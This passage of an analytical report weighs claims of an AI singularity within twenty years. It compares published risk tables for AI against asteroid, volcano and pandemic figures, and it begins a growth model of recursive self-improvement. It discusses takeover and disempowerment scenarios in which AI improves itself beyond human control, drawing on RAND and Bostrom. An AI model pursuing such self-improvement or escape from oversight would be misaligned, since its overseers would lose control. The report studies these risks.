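# Forecasts of an AI singularity within twenty years as a catastrophic risk

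## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

An AI singularity is a hypothesised point at which progress driven by artificial intelligence becomes so fast that people can no longer use past experience to predict what follows. Some lists of global hazards include an entry such as "AI singularity, within twenty years" alongside asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war. The mechanism usually proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same.

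The singularity row is a different sort of statement from the rows around it. An asteroid impact is a physical event whose harm depends on the size of the rock, and astronomers can estimate how often rocks of that size arrive. A singularity is a change in the pace of technology, and the row gives a deadline for it without naming any harm. To accept it as an entry in a table of disasters, a reader has to believe that AI will become able to run its own development, that this will happen within twenty years, that progress will then speed up enormously, and that people will fare very badly as a result. Several well-known writers on the subject hold some of these beliefs and reject others.

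The claim needs a calendar date, because the deadline moves later each time someone repeats "within twenty years". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He cited a colleague's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. To avoid the same ambiguity, he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. As of October 2026, the twenty-year claim means a singularity by the end of 2046.

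### Three meanings of "singularity"

The oldest version of the claim is the statistician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This describes a process and leaves open what the world looks like afterwards. Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge includes that condition when he quotes the passage, but some later writers cut it. Good also held that human survival depended on building the machine early, although his idea now appears in lists of catastrophic risks.

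Vinge defined the singularity by people's inability to predict what lies beyond it, calling it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He borrowed the word from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of accelerating technology approaching a singularity in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential and listed four ways to reach it: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. His definition makes the risk of catastrophe after the singularity awkward to estimate. If no present model works beyond that point, the probability has to come from what people know about the period leading up to it.

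The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea and changed it again. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes a period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, as biological thinking merges with technology. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) predicts more specifically that people will merge with AI around 2045, when nanotechnology will connect their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. That date therefore depends on nanotechnology and brain interfaces as well as on AI. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the 2005 argument and finds that it rests largely on extrapolating computer hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society.

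The three meanings are easy to conflate, and even the computer scientist Toby Walsh, a careful sceptic, does so. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) reports Kurzweil's date of 2045 and in the next sentence takes the singularity to be the moment when a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. This puts Kurzweil's date beside an event close to Good's.

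None of the three requires anything to become infinite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves "singularity" for an infinite change in finite time, and thinks the laws of physics probably rule it out. Walsh contrasts 1/(1 − t), which has a true singularity because it grows without limit as t approaches 1, with 2^t, which doubles with every unit of time but is finite at every date. Many proponents argue only for the second kind of growth, and Kurzweil accepts that rates of change will stay finite and calls the word "singularity" a metaphor. How fast growth must be to count is therefore a matter of convention. In this report, an intelligence explosion means AI improving AI so quickly that years of progress are compressed into months or less, and the twenty-year claim is about an event of that kind.

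None of these definitions includes catastrophe. Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity and expects it to transform life "profoundly for the better" if people meet the challenges on the way, though he adds that if they fail, "our very survival is in question". Vinge is gloomier. He lists physical extinction as one possibility and suspects there are worse ones. But he also describes a best case in which humans become their own successors and are kind to those who choose to stay as they are, so even his prediction that the human era will end is compatible with everyone surviving.

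### Four milestones that forecasts confuse

Much of the confusion about dates comes from treating four milestones as one.

- **Human-level AI** can do most or all intellectual work as well as people. Surveys and forecasting platforms draw the line in different places.
- **Full automation of AI research** means that AI systems do all the work of producing the next generation of AI, and no step needs a person.
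- **An intelligence explosion** is a speed of progress, the compression of years into months.
- **Superintelligence** is AI far beyond people in practically every kind of intellectual work, roughly Good's ultraintelligent machine.

They need not arrive in that order, and some may never arrive. Machines might automate AI research while still doing badly at other occupations, such as courtroom advocacy. They might also match the average professional in every occupation but fall short of the few researchers who produce the important ideas. Walsh makes a related point when he distinguishes the intelligence to do a task from the capability to improve one's own intelligence at it, since a system could do a task very well and still have little capability to improve itself.

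It is also coherent to forecast superintelligence without an intelligence explosion, as Walsh does. In 2016 he expected AI to exceed human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056, but argued that there would be no runaway. He said we might have to program much of the superhuman system "painfully ourselves". A survey that recorded only his date for superhuman AI would make him appear to predict a slightly later singularity.

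Vinge thought the gap between human-level AI and a singularity would be short. Hutter relays an argument from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, as worded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that implies a gap of four years. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and AIs running on those computers do the research. The first doubling after human equivalence takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … converges on four years. Kurzweil's dates are sixteen years apart: 2029 for a machine that can pass as human in a text conversation under strict rules, and 2045 for the merger. The comparison is loose, since he means something different by the second date. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, a four-year gap would make the twenty-year claim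 true, but a sixteen-year gap would put the singularity in 2056, which is too late. On Walsh's view it would never come.

### The chain from automation to catastrophe

The claim as it appears in a list of disasters needs four things to hold, each given the ones before it:

1. AI becomes able to automate AI research, early enough for the rest to follow by the end of 2046.
2. The loop accelerates, so that each round of improvement makes the next one come faster.
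3. The acceleration is large enough to compress years into months before something stops it.
4. The outcome is a catastrophe.

The third link can fail even if the second holds, because a machine can keep improving itself without taking off. Walsh gives an example in which each generation of a system improves by only half as much as the previous one. The system can go on improving forever, but it never gets beyond twice its starting intelligence. Hutter allows that engineering difficulties may stop the process well short of any physical limit, and that the result might then resemble an earlier jump in economic growth, such as the Industrial Revolution, or something "even less spectacular".

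Hutter also adopts a list of obstacles from the philosopher David Chalmers, which fits the chain fairly well. Structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns and limits to intelligence itself, threaten the second and third links. Manifestation obstacles (disasters, disinclination and active prevention) can interrupt the chain anywhere before the singularity. Disinclination, for example, might lead people who could start the loop to decide against it. Hutter considers this the most likely of all the obstacles to prevent a singularity, though he does not think it very likely.

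The probabilities of the links multiply, so someone who gives each link 80% ends with 51% for the singularity (the first three links) and 41% for the catastrophe. But a critic who splits a claim into enough pieces and doubts each one a little can make almost any claim look improbable. Making every estimate conditional helps correct for this. The probability for the third link should be what one would believe after learning that the first two were true. In a world where AI was already doing AI research at an accelerating pace, many people would revise their doubts about the rest.

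### What counts as a catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world. The term has no sharp lower boundary. Existential risk is narrower, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). He applies the term to an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasts such risks with endurable global risks. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

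Under the second half of Bostrom's definition, an AI outcome in which everyone lives but people permanently lose all influence over their future is an existential catastrophe. This part of the definition also leaves room for disagreement about values. Kurzweil sees his merger as the fulfilment of human potential, but he acknowledges that many commentators see it as the loss of something vital to humanity. Two people could agree on every fact about such a future and still enter different numbers in the table.

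Bostrom's list of ways in which intelligent life might end suddenly includes "badly programmed superintelligence", alongside nuclear holocaust and engineered pathogens. In his example, someone tells a system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the matter of the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The harm comes from a mistake in the machine's goals, so the entry also covers a superintelligence that engineers develop slowly, without a singularity.

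### Two formulas

That last possibility is why the probability of an AI catastrophe has two terms. Writing S for a singularity by the end of 2046:

P(catastrophe) = P(S) × P(catastrophe given S) + P(no S) × P(catastrophe given no S)

The first term is the risk in this row of the table, and the second covers all other AI catastrophes, such as those caused by using AI to make weapons. With invented figures of 30% for a singularity, 10% for a catastrophe if there is one and 2% if there is not, the first term is 3%, the second 1.4% and the total 4.4%. Listing the 30% beside the chance of an asteroid strike would overstate the total risk of an AI catastrophe roughly sevenfold. A singularity in 2045 might lead to a catastrophe in 2060, so anyone giving an estimate has to specify whether harm after 2046 counts.

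Tables of natural hazards usually work with annual probabilities, and forecasts about AI usually cover a span of years. To convert one into the other, suppose that an event has the same chance q of happening in every year. The chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − q)^n. If p is the probability over the whole span, this must equal 1 − p, and therefore

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

A 10% chance over twenty years is about 0.53% a year, or one in 190. Dividing by twenty gives 0.5%, which is close enough here, but the error grows with the probability. A 50% chance over twenty years is 3.4% a year, while division gives 2.5%.

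A constant yearly chance is a reasonable assumption for asteroids but a poor one for a singularity. If AI cannot yet do the research, the chance this year is close to zero, and most of the probability may fall in a few later years. Readers may also take "one in 190" to mean an event that recurs every couple of centuries, whereas a singularity would presumably happen only once, if at all. The annual figure is useful for comparing hazards, but it is not a forecast for any particular year.

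The inputs are judgements. Bostrom defines the probability of a risk as the best current subjective estimate. His example is the first atomic bomb test, before which there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but it was still a risk given what was known at the time.

Different evidence bears on each link. The evidence on when automation will arrive includes measured trends in what AI systems can do, the dates that experts and forecasters give, and direct observation of how much of the work in AI laboratories AI already does. The record of earlier forecasts helps show how much to trust any of these dates. Whether the loop accelerates is partly a question for economic theory about how much extra progress a given increase in research effort produces, and the same laboratories supply some of the data. The size of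 the acceleration depends on limits such as computing power and the time experiments take, which researchers try to model. The evidence on whether a singularity would lead to catastrophe includes arguments about goals and control, incidents with present-day systems, and expert elicitation, which means asking informed people for their probabilities because there is no past frequency to count.

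## How risk tables list AI beside natural and human-made hazards

Published tables of global risks usually put AI at or near the top. The AI figure is nearly always a judgement, while several of the other figures are based on craters, ash deposits and telescope surveys. None of the main tables has a row for a singularity. They list "superintelligent AI", "unaligned AI" or simply "AI", with outcomes ranging from a million deaths to human extinction, over ten years or a hundred. A number copied from one table into another can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

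### Four tables of judgements

The oldest of these tables comes from an informal poll at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008, reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For most hazards, they gave separate estimates for at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths and human extinction. The median estimate for extinction was 5% for superintelligent AI and 0.05% for the worst natural pandemic.

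At a million deaths the order reverses. Participants gave a natural pandemic a 60% chance of killing that many people and AI only 10%, lower than every other hazard on the list except a nanotechnology accident. AI ranks first only for extinction, where it ties with molecular nanotechnology weapons, a hazard missing from most later tables. The AI medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are both 5%, whereas the natural pandemic median falls from 5% to 0.05%. The typical participant seems to have thought that an AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

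Sandberg and Bostrom ask readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and this could have raised the medians. They also mention two biases that probably affected the answers. People tend to give a higher total when an event is split into named parts, and they tend to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. The participants were also self-selected, since they had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. The form did not list asteroids or volcanoes, though some participants wrote in asteroids and comets.

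The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known table in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks together. In *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, the economists Noy and Uher (2022) report some of his other figures: 3% for an engineered pandemic, and 0.01% each for a natural pandemic and a supervolcanic eruption. Ord offers all of these as one person's order-of-magnitude estimates and accepts that any of them could easily be off by a factor of three. Errors of that size would matter a good deal to a planner, but the estimate for AI, which is a thousand times the estimate for natural risks, would still be far higher.

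The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows how much informed people disagree, which a single author's figures can't. Its organisers put the same questions to specialists and to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and had them argue with one another for months. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The gap was similar for nuclear war, at 0.55% for nuclear specialists and 0.074% for superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters both gave about 0.004% for non-human causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, which, unlike AI and nuclear war, have physical records that constrain the estimates.

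The tournament also had a lower threshold, the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters put nuclear war (4%) above AI (about 2%) at this threshold, although they had ranked AI higher for extinction. The specialists put AI first on both questions, giving it 12% against 8% for nuclear war at the lower threshold. Whether AI ranks above nuclear war therefore depends on the group of forecasters and the number of deaths used as the threshold. It is also unclear which group deserves more trust on AI, since both underestimated how fast it would improve.

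Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong competitive record, estimates the chance of a nearer and less severe event, in which a hazard directly causes more than a million deaths in a single year within the ten years from 2024. Its table gives AI 10%, volcanoes 1% and asteroids 0.02%. War ranks highest at 23%, followed by natural pandemics at 22% and "the unexpected" at 21%.

The 10% for AI combines six forecasts of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group took the geometric mean of the odds: they converted each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplied the six odds together, took the sixth root and converted the result back into a probability, which gives 9.7%. Either this method or an ordinary average is defensible, but the ordinary average is 17%, nearly twice as high.

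One of the Samotsvety forecasters explained an estimate in enough detail for others to check. The forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't. The total is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%, which matches the highest of the six forecasts. This is the earlier two-term formula for the total risk of an AI catastrophe, with superintelligence in place of a singularity. Of the 40 percentage points, 12 come from scenarios without superintelligence, such as misuse of AI and wars fought with it. Even a forecaster who thinks superintelligence is close and dangerous would therefore be wrong to enter the whole 40% beside "singularity".

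Samotsvety's rows also overlap by design, so adding them together would count some deaths more than once. For example, if someone used an AI-designed biological weapon in a third world war, the deaths it caused would count under AI, biological weapons and the war.

The table below compares these four sources with a report from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In that report, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed six hazards for the US government and declined to give AI a number.

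| Source | Event | Period | AI figure | A natural hazard | Basis of the AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Human extinction | 2008 to 2100 | 5% | Natural pandemic, 0.05% | Median of an informal conference poll |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | A century from 2020 | 10% | All natural risks, about 0.01% | One author's judgement |
| Persuasion tournament | Human extinction | 2022 to 2100 | 3% (AI specialists); 0.38% (superforecasters) | Non-human causes, about 0.004% | Medians after months of debate |
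| Samotsvety | Over a million deaths in one year | Ten years from 2024 | 10% | Volcanoes, 1% | Six forecasts combined |
| Willis and colleagues | Global catastrophe | Thirty years | "Deeply uncertain" | Supereruption, about 1 in 15,000 a year | No figure, for lack of evidence |

### Where the natural figures come from

Scientists can count past asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid roughly 30 metres across, which could devastate a city, hits about once a century. One about 300 metres across, which could devastate a country, hits about once every 100,000 years, and one about 3 kilometres across, with global effects, about once every 10 million years. These estimates are based on the geological record of impacts and on observations of asteroids and comets that pass near the Earth. A supereruption, an explosive eruption that leaves about 1,000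 cubic kilometres of volcanic deposits, has an annual probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 15,000, which comes to 0.13% over twenty years.

Estimates of this kind can still change greatly. Noy and Uher report that researchers used to think supereruptions happened once every 100,000 to 200,000 years. A later analysis, which allowed for eruptions missing from the geological record, cut the interval to 17,000 years, raising the estimated frequency six- to twelvefold.

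A return period also gives only the frequency of eruptions, not their effect on people. At one supereruption every 17,000 years, the chance of one in a century is about 0.6%, so Ord's 0.01% for an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano implies that roughly one supereruption in sixty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Geologists can defend the 0.6% with evidence from deposits, but the one in sixty is a judgement about harvests, food stocks and politics. This makes the supervolcano estimate more like the one in the AI row than it first appears.

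Samotsvety took its figures for volcanoes, solar storms and asteroids from what it calls the "best model". An asteroid the size of the one that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 arrives about every 300 years, and the forecasters generously give it a 0.3% chance of hitting a sufficiently urban area. That gives a 0.01% chance of such a hit over ten years. An asteroid of about 100 metres arrives every 1,000 years, has a 3% chance of hitting such an area and a 66% chance of being deflected first, which adds another 0.01%.

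The forecasters relied more on judgement for the volcano row. A calculation from the frequency of large eruptions gave between 0.094% and 0.48% per decade, while a count of historical eruptions that would kill a million people today gave between zero and 2%. They chose 0.2% to 2% as "a judgment call". For solar storms their range runs from 0.00066% to 0.71%, a factor of about a thousand. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how deadly a great storm would be. Their estimates of how often one occurs differ by less than a factor of three, but they couldn't tell whether one in ten or one in ten thousand would kill a million people.

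### The survival argument and its limits

Another argument puts a ceiling on natural risks without listing any hazards. It uses the length of time that humans have already survived. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) develop it in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*. Suppose that natural causes have the same chance μ of wiping out humanity in every year. The probability of surviving T years is then

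(1 − μ)^T ≈ e^(−μT)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−14.3), or less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At a rate of 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, so a rate higher than that is unlikely, though the survival record doesn't rule it out.

The method is attractive because it covers natural hazards nobody has thought of. One objection is that people can only look back on a past they survived, so they would find an unbroken record even if their ancestors had been extremely lucky. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors examined this bias and concluded that it probably doesn't undermine their result. Their bound is loose, however. A rate of 1 in 14,000 a year is about 0.7% a century, seventy times Ord's figure for all natural risks. This is the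 highest rate consistent with the record, and a best estimate would be well below it.

Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on risk estimates for natural hazards, but not on those for AI, because advanced AI didn't exist during that time. This is the main reason the two kinds of entry differ. A pessimist about AI can put the risk at 50%, and an optimist at 0.01%, without contradicting any historical record.

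Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, thinks the survival argument is too reassuring about natural hazards as well. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he argues that deep history contains little information about how well modern global civilization would cope with a natural disaster. Small bands of foragers did not depend on electricity or on food from other continents. The solar storm of 1859, the Carrington Event, mainly damaged telegraph service. Noy and Uher cite an estimate that a storm of the same size today could leave about 130 million Americans without power for months or years, but they also cite engineers who expect voltage instability to cause only short interruptions.

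Baum's objection seems stronger for global catastrophe than for extinction. A civilization can be more fragile than a band of foragers even as the species becomes harder to kill, because billions of people are now spread across every continent but Antarctica, and some have stored food. The bound of 1 in 14,000 applies only to extinction, so it is not evidence against a volcanic winter that kills a billion people. The survival argument therefore lends little support to tables with a lower threshold, such as Samotsvety's, and the gap between their natural rows and their AI row is less well supported.

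### How Noy and Uher came to rank AI highest

Noy and Uher wanted economists to prepare for disasters larger than the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. They reviewed solar flares, supervolcanoes, high-mortality pandemics and misaligned AI, and concluded that AI most likely poses the greatest global catastrophic and existential risk of the four. Their AI figures are based on opinion, supplemented in one case by extrapolation. Someone compiling a table might still mistake their ranking for a measurement, because the paper appeared in an academic journal and discusses measured ash clouds, blackouts and plague mortality at length.

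Several of those figures are dates for human-level AI, which is only the first step from automation to catastrophe, and they don't measure harm. Noy and Uher cite surveys in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI doing most human tasks by 2040 to 2050, or of AI outperforming people at everything by 2063. In one of the surveys, by Müller and Bostrom, respondents also gave about one chance in three that superintelligence would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That estimate covers a much wider range of outcomes than extinction, and it applies only if superintelligence is developed.

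The date closest to the twenty-year claim comes from Alexey Turchin. As Noy and Uher report it, he combined a poll that gave a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence within ten to fifteen years with extrapolations of technical progress, and estimated that AI capable of causing a global catastrophe could be possible as early as 2030 to 2040. In *Assessing the Future Plausibility of Catastrophically Dangerous AI* (2019), Turchin looked for the earliest plausible arrival, arguing that people who care about safety should prepare for that and not for the median. He extrapolated the growth of neural networks and of the hardware available for AI research, and also used some very long-run models of accelerating history.

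Turchin's estimate also covers narrow AI, meaning systems that are good at one kind of task, such as a program that helps design a pathogen. The dates "2030 to 2040" are the early end of a range for a capability that need not involve self-improvement, and Turchin gives no probability that a catastrophe will follow. A compiler would have to substitute a different event and drop the words "as early as" to turn this into "AI singularity, within twenty years". Noy and Uher do neither. However, their use of the estimate fits poorly with their earlier remark in the same section that historical data and extrapolation can't be used to assess the risk from AI reliably.

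For the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, Noy and Uher rely on two numbers, 5% from the Oxford poll and 10% from Ord. They describe the Oxford figure as the highest in that survey, although nanotechnology weapons had the same median. They also mention a paper by Turchin and Denkenberger that ranks AI first. Their long-range probabilities of extinction or existential catastrophe from pandemics also come from the Oxford poll and Ord. When they place AI above pandemics, they are therefore repeating the order in those two sources, not adding a third judgement.

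The comparison with solar flares is less direct because neither the poll nor the figures Noy and Uher take from Ord include them. For flares, Noy and Uher give physical frequencies. Most of the literature treats a storm like the one in 1859 as a once-in-a-century event, though one analysis puts the chance at only 0.46% to 1.88% per decade. A superflare strong enough to threaten extinction might occur once in 20 million years. If the table ranked hazards by frequency, great solar storms would be near the top. AI comes first only because the authors Noy and Uher cite expect an AI catastrophe to be far worse.

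The ranking could still be right. In the Oxford poll and in Ord's book, the same people judged several hazards side by side, which keeps the definitions consistent between rows and gives some reason to trust the comparison. But the evidence is very uneven. Noy and Uher quote estimated losses of 0.5 to 2.6 trillion dollars for a severe solar storm, but they found no estimate of the economic damage from AI or of what it would cost to reduce the risk. They also looked for studies of catastrophes that might result from people merging with AI and found none, so there is no catastrophe figure, even a second-hand one, for Kurzweil's version of the singularity.

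### Why RAND gave AI no probability

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next thirty years. The act covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The resulting report, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, estimates their likelihood "where feasible".

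The feasibility of estimating a probability varied by hazard. Asteroids and supereruptions have the return periods given above. For climate change, the probability of warming by more than four degrees is put at less than 1%. Published estimates for a nuclear war this century range from negligible to over 80%, and Willis and colleagues report only that range. They write that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is "deeply uncertain" and depends on human decisions about safety and use, among many other factors.

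Deep uncertainty, as a technical term, means that analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, which model describes the main forces at work, what probabilities to give the important variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. All three arguably apply to AI. Specialists dispute whether AI will keep improving as developers add computing power and data, nobody has frequency data for the variables in any of the models, and some people would welcome futures that others regard as a catastrophe.

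Willis and colleagues say they did not centre the report on probabilities partly because the evidence is thin. Supervolcanoes have precedents only in the distant past, and AI risk is entirely new. The team considered formal expert elicitation but judged that it would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood risks. For these, they would have low confidence in a probability "derived from any source for the foreseeable future".

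Their other reason is that the six hazards are hard to compare. Analysts often put different risks on one scale by multiplying probability by consequence, but these hazards arise from very different processes, and the evidence about each is of a different kind. A column of probabilities would put one in 15,000, obtained from geology, next to a percentage obtained by asking people, and the two would appear equally reliable. Willis and colleagues instead asked the same questions about each hazard: how it might unfold, what the consequences would be, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. They argue that laying out a sequence of events shows where someone could intervene, which a single probability can't do.

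According to a footnote in the report, low confidence in an estimate does not mean low probability. "Deeply uncertain" in the likelihood column therefore does not rank AI below asteroids, and reading the entry as close to zero would be as wrong as reading it as high.

Most of the AI chapter is about dangers more ordinary than a singularity. Willis and colleagues think that AI mainly makes existing risks worse, and they compare it to petrol on a fire. A faulty warning system might lead a leader to believe that a nuclear attack had begun. Software for discovering drugs might help someone design a chemical or biological weapon, though making the substance would still be hard. Attackers might mislead the systems that monitor a power grid. The authors say that existing or near-future AI would be enough for all of this, without superintelligence.

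In a section on "global human disempowerment", Willis and colleagues list recursive self-improvement as one way AI might become too capable for people to control. They call the likelihood of such a takeover over a century unknowable. Over the next thirty years, they write, there is "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur". Thirty years from 2024 is 2054, so this judgement covers the whole period of the twenty-year claim, which ends in 2046.

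This judgement is weaker than it sounds because, according to the report's own table, there is little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling on AI risk of any kind. A reader should therefore expect a lack of compelling evidence for one scenario whether or not the scenario is likely. The footnote supporting the sentence cites a piece on AI consciousness and a paper on whether the "emergent abilities" of language models are a mirage. Neither topic settles whether AI could take over its own development by 2054. The chapter is also dated, with GPT-4 and PaLM among its examples of language models. The sentence is best read as an accurate report of how little evidence Willis and colleagues found in the literature, and it is poor grounds for a small number in the table.

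Willis and colleagues mention some elicited probabilities, which they treat as evidence of opinion in the field, but leave them out of the summary. In surveys of machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2022, the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction was 5%, and in a similar survey in 2019 it was 2%. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The people questioned were similar to the expert half of the persuasion tournament, and the chapter doesn't compare their answers with the superforecasters' much lower ones.

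### Scores and official registers

Some rankings use scores instead of probabilities. David Darling, an astronomer and science writer, and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, an astrobiologist, rate threats on a scale from 0 to 10. Such a scale is ordinal, meaning it ranks threats without measuring the distance between them. A threat scored 8 ranks above one scored 4, but it isn't necessarily twice as likely or twice as bad, and no formula converts either score into an annual probability. If the score combines likelihood with severity, as many such scales do, readers can't tell whether AI outranks an asteroid because the scorer thinks it more probable, more imminent, or more deadly.

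The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranks risks by how severe the respondents to its annual survey expect them to be, so a high rank does not mean a high probability. Its AI category, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", is broad enough to include both job losses and loss of control over AI. The British government's 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a long-term, "chronic" risk and gave narrower examples, such as harmful disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness. The government has since moved its chronic risks into a separate Chronic Risks Analysis.

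The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction worked with the International Science Council on a set of common hazard definitions, published in 2020. Existential risk entered this work in 2023, when a briefing note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential supplemented the definitions. The two bodies also commissioned a review, by Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, to introduce the subject and inform the note.

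Listing AI's harms separately makes each entry clearer, but it also tempts people to combine the probabilities. In a recent Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, 272 specialists considered 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged that, if present practices continue, 18 of them each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, since either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars qualified. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warn against this kind of calculation because the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact.

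## The theory of self-improving AI: when progress would accelerate

When an AI system helps to build a better one, the gains might grow from one generation to the next or shrink towards nothing. The outcome depends on how much each improvement helps with finding the next. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, but his definition doesn't guarantee it.

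### Good's argument as premises

David Chalmers restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010) in a form that makes its assumptions easier to check. He uses "AI" for a system at human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
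2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only if there are no "defeaters", the obstacles that Hutter adopted from him, such as a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers also allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after", so a reader could accept the whole argument and still reject the twenty-year claim.

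Chalmers defends the second premise by looking at how people would build the first human-level system. If they use a method they can extend, such as machine learning, extending it should produce AI+. Walsh replies that learning algorithms often plateau on a task, and no amount of tuning gets them past it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which requires each gain in intelligence to bring a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, over many generations. Good's wording is consistent with both steady and shrinking gains. If every generation is 10% better than the one before, the fiftieth is about 117 times better than the original. If the gains halve each time, as in Walsh's example, the fiftieth is still less than twice as good as the original.

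Chalmers supports the premise by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their ability is small on the scale Chalmers has in mind, yet Turing helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but it covers only the human range, and Turing worked when there was a great deal left to discover. It is weak evidence about how much a machine already far more capable than Turing would gain from a small further increase in ability.

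Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so "a comparable gain" means little until someone chooses a scale. The premise is also about gains per generation, whereas the twenty-year claim is about gains per year. If every generation took twice as long to build as the last, AI could improve by 10% each generation while its yearly gains shrank toward zero.

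### A growth model

Recent work avoids some of these difficulties by measuring efficiency. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that a given stock of computer chips can do. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable AI. Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for growth of this kind:

dA/dt = c L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more people working at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

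g = c L^λ A^(−β)

With β = 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples, so the research workforce has to grow to keep progress steady. If L grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of A settles at g = (λ/β)n. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Researchers estimate r from history roughly by comparing doublings. If efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

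Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Every doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers, so L is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

g = c A^(λ−β)

with a new constant c. If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

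The speed of the acceleration follows from the same equation. Because g varies as A to the power λ − β, it changes over time according to dg/dt = (λ − β)g². Starting from an initial growth rate g₀, the solution is

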